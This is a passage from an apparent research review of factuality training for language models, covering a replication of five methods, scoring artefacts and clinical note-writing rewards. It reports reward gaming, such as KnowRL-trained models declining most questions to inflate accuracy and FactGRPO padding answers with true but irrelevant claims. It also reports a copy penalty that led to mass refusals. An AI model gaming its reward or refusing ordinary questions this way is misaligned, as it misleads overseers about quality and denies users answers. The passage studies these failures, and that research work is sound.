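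In the replication by Amatya and colleagues, FLAME kept about half of its advantage in factuality but not its helpfulness. They had to replace reward models that the original team never released and a judge that its provider had retired, so they could not isolate the cause. FLAME's final preference training slightly lowered the biography score in both studies, from 49.5 to 47.9 in the original and from 54.6 to 54.2 in the replication. FLAME still scored higher than standard training because its score was higher after the supervised stage and standard preference training lowered the score more.

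KnowRL's gain reproduced, but it is mostly an artefact of how accuracy is measured. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, excludes every question the model declines, and training raised the share of declined questions from 10.2% to 93.0%. Of 500 questions, the starting model attempted 449 and got 9 right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right. The reward favours declining when the chance of a correct answer is below two thirds, and on such questions the chance is far lower. Four of the replication's own KnowRL training runs also ended with the model declining at least 96% of the training questions. A run that used the paper's learning rate and preliminary supervised stage avoided this.

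FactGRPO's result is weak evidence about the original method. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, using 32 processors for the training alone. The replication ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small adapter, a set of added parameters that leaves the original ones fixed. The first run also omitted the relevance term, though a second run that included it gave similar results. Amatya and colleagues accept that their shorter run does not refute the method. They also list the released code's zero weight on detail as a discrepancy, but Chen and colleagues' main model used the same weight.

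FAITH's gain was about a quarter of the published gain after one fifth of a pass through the training data. The model almost never declined to answer a question, although the estimator marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown to the model.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five original teams, but only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied the data for the retrieval stage too late for the replication runs and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. None of the five teams appears to have published a response.

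### The same model and the same tests

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each method, again using small adapters. They used VeriScore to score long answers, both biographies and responses to Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information. They also calculated a second score with a relevance filter, which gives no credit for supported claims that do not address the prompt.

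| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography precision, filtered | Biography F1, filtered | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 62.4% |
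| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 10.1% |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's filtered F1 on biographies. This F1 depends on K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall, and the rise is no longer significant if K is increased from 20 to 23.

The other is FAITH's filtered precision, an artefact of very short answers. Its supervised stage uses short reference answers and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and the scoring gives such answers zero precision. Excluding them would raise precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

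Some models got worse on short questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. With the other three methods, it stayed within two points of the untrained model's accuracy. FactGRPO answered more SimpleQA questions than before training, but the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 18.1% to 8.9%.

Each method starts with supervised fine-tuning or a model that has already had it. Where Amatya and colleagues could test that stage alone, the later reward or preference training changed long-answer precision and F1 by less than three points, and none of the differences was significant. They suggest that the supervised stage determines the length and format of the answers and leaves later training little room. But too little training through small adapters would produce the same pattern. FactAlign's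 released model supports this second explanation, since it improved on its starting model while the version trained on the small training budget did not.

Each method was run only once, so chance could also have hidden a modest gain or produced a small one. The comparison is good evidence that the published gains do not transfer easily to a new setup with modest resources, but it doesn't show what the methods achieve at full scale.

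### Irrelevant claims again

The replication confirms that FactGRPO can reward claims that are true but irrelevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. That answer received 0.93 from the factuality term and nothing from the relevance term, which can add at most 0.1. The example comes from the run trained without the relevance term, but the reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims in the second run.

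It is less clear that training made this padding more common. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 of FactGRPO's 490 biographies (36%), the lowest count among the methods that wrote full-length answers. The highest was 223 (46%). On Alpaca-Fact, the filter lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by about 13. The incentive to pad is real, but this short training run gives only weak evidence that the model learned to exploit it.

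The methods' rewards also gave conflicting results. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, and FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than the FLAME-trained model's.

### Scores that move with the scoring method

Much larger changes came from scoring the same answers differently.

| Change in scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
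| Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Applying the relevance filter | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Raising K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1 falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Using another model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

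Among the models that wrote full-length answers, the largest effect of training on precision was KnowRL's loss of seven points on biographies.

Changing K hardly affected the order of the models, and FactGRPO and FAITH did badly on TruthfulQA under both graders. Changing the evidence source mattered more because it changed the ranking. With web search, FactGRPO and FLAME were slightly less precise than the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both were more precise than the untrained model, and FactGRPO's advantage was significant. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so many of the rejected claims were probably true but missing from the article.

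Repeating the same scoring procedure also gave different results. Two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate test, Amatya and colleagues used another scorer, SAFE, to score one model twice on 64 prompts, and the two F1 values differed by 1.5 points. That is more than half of the 2.7-point gain they measured for FactAlign's released model. They therefore scored that model and its starting model together on the same prompts, which makes the gain more credible than if they had scored the two models separately.

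### Which verdicts were right?

Two of the replication's authors labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare, and both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where they agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

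VeriScore's precision figures are therefore probably too low. If those rates applied to all the biographies, a measured precision of 35% would mean the evidence supported about 57% of the claims (0.97 × 35 + 0.35 × 65). This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates exclude cases where the annotators disagreed. The relevance filter was also too strict. Where the annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so padding does less harm than the table suggests.

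A reward with this pattern of errors discourages many supported claims along with the unsupported ones. Such errors can occur even with a transcript. In the Thai experiment, nearly a third of the statements GPT-5 rejected were supported.

GPT-4o, which supplied the reward in the Oracle experiment, may err in the other direction, by accepting some unsupported statements. For *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had clinical experts label 1,036 pairs of texts drawn from real hospital notes and the claims that models had extracted from them. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the pairs in which one text supported the other, but 14% of the pairs it judged to be supported were not. These rates may differ for conversations.

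### Is a clinical reward deterministic?

The reward used by Jhaveri and colleagues can give the same note different scores, because GPT-4o extracts and judges the claims in every new note, and either step can vary. They repeatedly call the reward deterministic and say that this makes the method reproducible, but only the evidence is fixed, since it comes from the transcript and a stored list of dialogue claims rather than from search results.

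How much a model's output varies between runs depends on the task and the settings. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model extracted legal issues from the same 50 court judgments twice. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero and a fixed random seed, agreement between the two runs was 78.3% F1, compared with 88.1% between two human experts.

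Results for radiology reports are better. RadMatch counts errors by matching the findings in two reports. With the temperature at zero, it returned the same count in every run of its developers' tests (*RadMatch*, 2026) for 99.5% of report pairs on two datasets and 76% on a third. Changing the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests altered 7% to 26% of the counts. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested the same method on 50 pairs and found identical scores across five runs for 82% of them at zero temperature, but for only 10% with the default settings.

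Random variation of this kind is unlikely to explain the Oracle result. If repeating the extraction typically moved one note's precision by five points in either direction, the average over 200 notes would move by about 0.35 points, far less than the reported gain of 5.5.

The same variation matters more when training compares drafts within a group of three. If their true scores differ by only two or three points, chance variation in claim extraction can change which draft is reinforced. These errors tend to cancel out over many updates, so they probably make training less efficient more than they push the model in the wrong direction.

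Consistent extraction errors are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. Munnangi and colleagues had four models split 2,168 hospital notes into facts. For discharge summaries, one model produced 1.55 facts per sentence and another 0.60. When clinicians reviewed 20 of the splits, they found only one that captured everything in the note. If the extractor misses an invented allergy, the allergy never reaches the checker and doesn't lower the note's score. Storing the dialogue's claims has a similar drawback, because the recall term never rewards the policy for recording a fact that is missing from the stored list.

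Kalavantavanich and colleagues avoid part of this problem by judging the note's statements without first extracting claims from them, but their completeness score still depends on an extracted list of facts.

### When the reward is also the metric

Even a perfectly repeatable score is weak evidence of improvement if the model was trained on it, as in the Oracle experiment. Kalavantavanich and colleagues used different models for training and testing but acknowledge that their main metrics were also training rewards.

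Chen and colleagues took the same precaution, using Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check claims during training and VeriScore's original, smaller models to produce the final scores. They still list the risk that their model learned VeriScore's quirks. They did no human evaluation because they considered it too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer.

Using a different grader model does not fix a flaw in how a measure is defined. KnowRL's accuracy would have risen under any competent grader, because the formula ignored the questions that the trained model declined to answer. Claim precision has a similar flaw in clinical notes because it counts all errors equally. A trained model could replace three trivial errors with one dangerous one and score better under every checker that applies this definition.

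A test that measures something different can expose such a problem. When Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected their judge with labels on the untrained model's notes, completeness rose but separately rated quality fell. The run would have looked successful on the completeness score alone. The researchers caution that their quality ratings also come from a model and do not establish clinical accuracy.

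No other team appears to have rerun the Oracle experiment. The closest attempt, the Thai run with a similar reward, reproduced the gain in completeness but not in precision. The two experiments differed too much for this to refute the original result. But the evidence for a reduction in unsupported claims still comes from a single experiment, scored by the same model that supplied the reward.

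## Do the gains hold outside the training domain?

A trained model can do well on test visits that resemble its training visits and worse on everything else. A clinic that adopts it may need it to handle conversations from another source, other doctors and patients, transcripts full of speech-recognition errors, or another kind of document. The published gains in completeness carried over almost fully to new conversations and a new clinic, but the gains in precision either shrank or were too small to distinguish from chance. Evidence on other kinds of writing comes mostly from open-domain question answering.

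### From generated dialogues to ACI-Bench

Jhaveri and colleagues trained on dialogues that a language model had probably generated from existing notes. They then tested the same models, without further training, on ACI-Bench. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, describe how people produced its 207 visits, which are of three kinds:

- **Natural conversation (112 visits):** a doctor and a lay volunteer act out a visit from a list of symptoms.
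- **Virtual scribe (40 visits):** the doctor also addresses a scribe, introducing the patient beforehand and dictating findings or the plan afterwards.
- **Virtual assistant (55 visits):** the doctor gives spoken commands to a device, such as asking it to show the patient's diabetes results.

Medical experts wrote the scribe and assistant visits from their experience of real ones. All the visits were originally made for marketing demonstrations. ACI-Bench differs from the generated dialogues in who wrote the conversations and how the doctors talk, but it is not obviously harder. A dictated plan already reads like part of a note, so the model has less to work out. This may be one reason the untrained model's precision was higher on ACI-Bench (88.6%) than on the generated dialogues (84.4%).

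The table shows the ACI-Bench scores. The last two columns give the gains over the untrained model in percentage points, with the gains on the generated dialogues in brackets.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Precision gain | Recall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 65.2% | | |
| After three passes through the data | 90.8% | 69.7% | 2.2 (5.5) | 4.4 (4.6) |
| After two passes, with the reward gate | 89.6% | 69.6% | 1.0 (5.6) | 4.4 (4.3) |

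The recall gain carried over in both runs. This agrees with the GPT-5 comparison described earlier, in which omissions fell most in the Subjective and Plan sections. The precision gain shrank by more than half in the longer run and by more than four fifths in the gated run.

The gain on ACI-Bench was smaller partly because precision started higher, leaving fewer errors to remove. On the generated dialogues, the longer run cut the unsupported share of claims from 15.6% to 10.1%, a drop of 5.5 points, or 35%. The same proportional cut on ACI-Bench would have raised precision by 4.0 points, but the actual gain was 2.2. By this estimate, the higher starting precision accounts for about 1.5 points of the 3.3-point difference between the two gains.

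A limit in the measurement could explain the rest. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly rejects 8.6% of all claims on both datasets, whatever the model writes. The truly unsupported share would then have fallen from 7.1% to 1.6% on the generated dialogues and from 2.8% to 0.6% on ACI-Bench, a 78% reduction on both. But 8.6% is a high false-alarm rate, given that Munnangi and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed only 4% of supported pairs in hospital notes.

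The gated run does not fit this explanation either. It matched the longer run's precision on the generated dialogues, so if the rate of false alarms were fixed, the two runs should have had equal precision on ACI-Bench too. The gated run's precision there was 1.2 points lower. Some of the precision gain may therefore have been specific to the training collection.

Chance is another possible explanation. ACI-Bench has three test sets of 40 visits each, and Jhaveri and colleagues do not say how many visits they used. If precision has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across notes, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the average is 1.6 points for 40 notes and 0.9 points for 120. A two-point gain on one test set would be weak evidence, and so would the difference between the two trained models. The recall gain is less likely to be due to chance because it is larger and appeared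 in both runs.

### Visits from a new clinic

Kalavantavanich and colleagues tested their models on ThaiClinicBench, a set of 44 real outpatient visits from a Thai clinic that they did not use for training. They call it an out-of-distribution test, though they do not describe how the clinic's patients or doctors differ from those in the training data. The conversations average 703 words instead of 328. The language, human transcription and model judges stayed the same.

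All the models in this table used the ASCRIBE prompt. The last column counts only facts in the three most important levels.

| Model | Training | Precision | Completeness | Completeness, important facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 87.0% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Supervised, real visits | 85.3% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | ASCRIBE rewards, real visits | 89.4% | 64.0% | 72.1% |
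| Gemma-4-E4B | ASCRIBE rewards, synthetic visits | 89.6% | 69.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | ASCRIBE rewards, both | 85.2% | 70.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | 89.2% | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt only | 98.3% | 62.6% | 74.6% |

Training on real visits with the ASCRIBE rewards raised completeness by 17.4 points, almost the same as the 17.9 points on the original test visits. Precision rose by 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 on the original visits. With only 44 visits, the larger precision gain is weak evidence that the reward improves precision more at a new clinic than at a familiar one.

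The simpler reward for completeness and grounding gave similar results. With the standard prompt, it raised completeness from 42.5% to 63.7%, while precision fell from 87.7% to 86.9%. With that prompt, it therefore did not raise precision on either set of Thai visits.

With the standard prompt and real training visits, supervised fine-tuning lowered precision by 3.8 points at the new clinic, compared with 9.6 points on the original test visits. A developer who measured the drop at only one site would have had a poor estimate of the drop at the other.

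The Gemma model trained on synthetic visits wrote more complete notes than any of the prompted frontier models. It matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on precision, but 10.4% of its statements were unsupported, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.4. By the same rough estimate as before, the trained Gemma model would write about seven or eight times as many unsupported statements as GPT-5.4. It would also write about 16% more unsupported statements than the untrained Gemma model, but 50% more supported ones.

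### Training on synthetic visits

The result for synthetic visits matters to hospitals that cannot use recorded consultations for training. Kalavantavanich and colleagues generated a conversation to fit each physician's note from the training visits. They built a graph of the topics that follow one another in real consultations and chose a path through it that suited the note. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B then played the doctor and the patient, one topic at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each stretch of dialogue against ten rules, including a ban on medical information that was not in the note. The pipeline retried a failed stretch up to three times and kept the last attempt even if it still failed.

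This produced 295 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted new reference facts from the generated dialogue, so the reward did not depend on details the two speakers had not mentioned.

At the new clinic, the model trained on these conversations scored 5.7 points higher on completeness than the one trained on real visits, and about the same on precision. This is possibly because a conversation written from a note consists largely of facts worth recording, so the model may learn to record nearly everything in a conversation. The experiment does not test this explanation, and some of the difference could be chance, since there was only one training run for each kind of data.

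Combining real and synthetic visits lowered precision to 85.2%. Kalavantavanich and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conversation differ too much to mix naively, since the synthetic dialogues only partly reproduce the hesitations and colloquial expressions of real speech.

A hospital could use the method to avoid training the note-writing model on patients' recorded words, but it would still need real clinical material. Each synthetic visit began with a physician's note, and the topic graph came from real conversations.

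### Transcripts with recognition errors

The tests described so far used human-made transcripts or, for the synthetic visits, text that had never been speech. Kalavantavanich and colleagues also ran the ThaiClinicBench recordings through a speech recogniser adapted to Thai clinical speech. Its word error rate was 29.2%, or about 29 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken.

Every model was less precise and less complete on automatic transcripts than on human ones, and precision fell sharply. On human transcripts, models trained with these rewards had scored between 85% and 90% for precision. On automatic transcripts, they scored 72.7% with the ASCRIBE rewards and between 65.1% and 69.9% with the simpler reward. The share of unsupported statements therefore rose from 10–15% to 27–35%, a much larger change than any reward produced.

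The trained models generally lost more than the frontier models. Training may have made them fragile, but the frontier models are also far larger and may be better at guessing what a garbled phrase was meant to be. Comparing the trained models with the untrained Gemma model would better separate these two explanations. Part of the larger loss may also come from the trained models' higher starting coverage. If recognition errors destroy a fifth of the facts in every note, a model that covered 70% loses 14 points and one that covered 58% loses about 12.

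Still, there is good reason to expect a reward computed on clean transcripts to cause this problem. In training, the transcripts match what the speakers said, so the policy almost always earns reward for recording a detail from them and is never penalized for trusting the text. It has no chance to learn that an odd drug name or an implausible number may be a speech recognition error.

The completeness reward makes this worse by favouring details that come up only once. If a detail depends on three words and the recogniser gets each one right 71% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 36% of the time. If the patient repeats the detail, the chance that at least one version is transcribed correctly rises to 59%. A short note that covers the main complaint relies mostly on details that people repeat, while a fuller note adds many that they mention once. These figures exaggerate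 the damage, because real recognition errors cluster and many are harmless, but the fuller note is still more exposed to them.

A checker that reads the same automatic transcript as the note-writer cannot catch transcription errors. A better design would give the note-writer the automatic transcript and check the note's claims against the human one. A misheard dose would then lower the reward, and the note-writer might learn to leave out doubtful details. Kalavantavanich and colleagues call for training that is more robust to recognition errors, but they do not try this design. They also do not say which transcript the judge used in their own test. If it was the human one, some of the statements marked unsupported accurately repeated errors in the automatic transcript.

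Olev and Alumäe report a more encouraging result, although their reward counted matching medical terms instead of supported claims. They trained the smaller Voxtral model on clean transcripts and then tested it on audio. Switching from transcripts to audio lowered its term F1 from 0.507 to 0.486 before reinforcement learning, and from 0.555 to 0.544 after. Reinforcement learning on clean text did not make this model more sensitive to the switch, and may have made it less sensitive.

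But the audio was synthetic speech, which was far easier to transcribe than the Thai recordings. Olev and Alumäe found that the original small Voxtral model had a median word error rate of only 1.3% on the synthetic speech.

Olev and Alumäe also tested their finished systems on 272 recordings of acted interviews. The larger system, trained on transcripts, scored 0.563 on synthetic conversations and 0.555 on the acted interviews. The smaller system, trained on synthetic audio, fell further, from 0.543 to 0.505. They suggest that training on text kept the larger model from adapting to the sound of synthetic voices, but acknowledge that its size could also explain the difference.

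A variant of the small system that listed facts before writing the note fell only from 0.526 to 0.510, which left it slightly ahead of the ordinary version on the acted interviews. The paper does not report scores on these recordings from before reinforcement learning, so the gain from training is unknown there. The reported hallucination rates cover only the synthetic conversations.

### Other questions and other sources

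In open-domain writing, Chen and colleagues tested FactGRPO on six sets of questions. They made the training questions by having a language model imitate real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and factual questions from the part of LongFact not reserved for testing. LongFact is therefore the test set closest to the training questions. Like WildChat, AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard contain requests from real users. The biography set repeats one request with different names.

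The arrows show the change from the untrained Llama model to the trained one. The third column gives the relative reduction in the share of claims that are unsupported, and the win rate compares the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Test set | Precision | Cut in unsupported share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 49% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
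| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 49% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 51% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 43% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 42% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 29% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |

Precision rose on every set, and sets closer to the training questions had no special advantage. LongFact, the closest set, had by far the highest win rate, so similarity to the training questions may help an answer's overall quality more than its accuracy. The proportional cut in errors was smallest for biographies. The model answers from memory, so training can teach it to leave out doubtful dates and jobs but cannot supply facts about people it knows little about.

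Precision rose most on Factory-Hard, but there is some reason to doubt this result. The trained model answered these difficult, human-checked questions without a search tool, yet it made more than twice as many supported claims as before. Its answers also had the lowest win rate of the six sets. Some of the extra claims may be correct but less relevant, like those Chen and colleagues noticed in other training runs.

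Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and kept three collections entirely out of the training. ClapNQ has questions that call for a connected answer from a passage, ELI5 has requests for plain explanations, and ExpertQA has questions written by specialists. The untrained models copied the least and made the most errors on ELI5 and ExpertQA, where a good answer has to combine and explain the evidence. The table gives the error rate for sentences the models wrote themselves, averaged over the four models.

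| Training | ClapNQ | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 5.4% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 6.0% | 13.1% | 14.3% |
| Sentence-level reward | 4.8% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 5.5% | 13.1% | 14.1% |

Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate for all four models on all three collections. The median reduction was 38%, compared with 32% on the two collections used for training. A judge not used in training measured the errors. These results are good evidence that the models learned more than patterns specific to particular questions.

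The ordinary rewards transferred about as well by this measure, and the plain sentence-level reward had the lowest average error rate on all three. Their shortcuts also transferred. On Qwen3.5-9B, the copy penalty led the model to decline 64.5% of questions on ASQA, which was part of the training data, and an average of about 83% on the other four collections. With the KL penalty, it declined 14.7% on ASQA and an average of about 25% on the others. The sentence-level reward increased copying on every collection. Only Authored-Sentence Credit, in every case, both reduced errors and increased the number of supported sentences that the models wrote themselves.

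Some weaknesses are easier to see on unfamiliar questions. When Pham and colleagues removed the test for empty sentences from their method, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate rose from 4.0% to 5.2% on ASQA and from 3.7% to 7.5% on ExpertQA, which is higher than the untrained model's 6.2%. They did only one run without the test, but the result suggests that a developer could drop a useful safeguard because it seems to matter little on familiar data.

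Similar proportional reductions can also leave very different error rates. After training with Authored-Sentence Credit, 7.1% of Llama-3.2-3B's own sentences were unsupported on RAGTruth, compared with 25.0% on ExpertQA. Both rates had fallen by more than a third, but the RAGTruth rate would be a poor guide to how far a specialist could trust the model.

These tests change the questions more than the form of the writing, since the models still answer in prose. Gains can be harder to transfer to a different form. In the replication by Amatya and colleagues, the two methods built around short answers did not improve long answers.

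### Specialties, note types and general text

Neither Jhaveri and colleagues nor Kalavantavanich and colleagues report results by medical specialty. An average across specialties could hide one in which the reward works badly. Specialties differ, for instance, in how much of an examination doctors describe aloud. In ACI-Bench, 201 of the 207 notes have an examination section, and annotators removed findings that the conversation did not support, so nearly every visit has spoken findings for the model to record. If a doctor examines a rash or a scar in silence, the model must either leave the finding out or invent it. Good results on ACI-Bench do not show which it would do.

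Both teams trained and tested their models only on SOAP notes. A discharge summary or a referral letter draws on test results and earlier records as well as conversation, so the reward would have to check claims against more evidence. The preference training for discharge instructions described earlier used hospital records. That work shows that automatic checks can help with another kind of document, but not that a model trained on SOAP notes would write that document well.

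The experiments also do not show whether training on general text helps with clinical notes. Chen and colleagues and Pham and colleagues did not test their models on notes, and the two clinical teams did not test theirs on general questions. FactGRPO seems the less promising starting point, because it teaches a model which remembered facts to trust. A model writing a clinical note should not add facts about the patient from memory, and habitually adding medical background, even if true, would create unsupported statements.

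Authored-Sentence Credit is closer to the clinical task because it rewards the model for restating evidence it has just read. It might transfer better, apart from the weakness with missing information described earlier. Training on clinical notes would probably do little to help a model answer questions from memory, because the transcript always supplies the facts.
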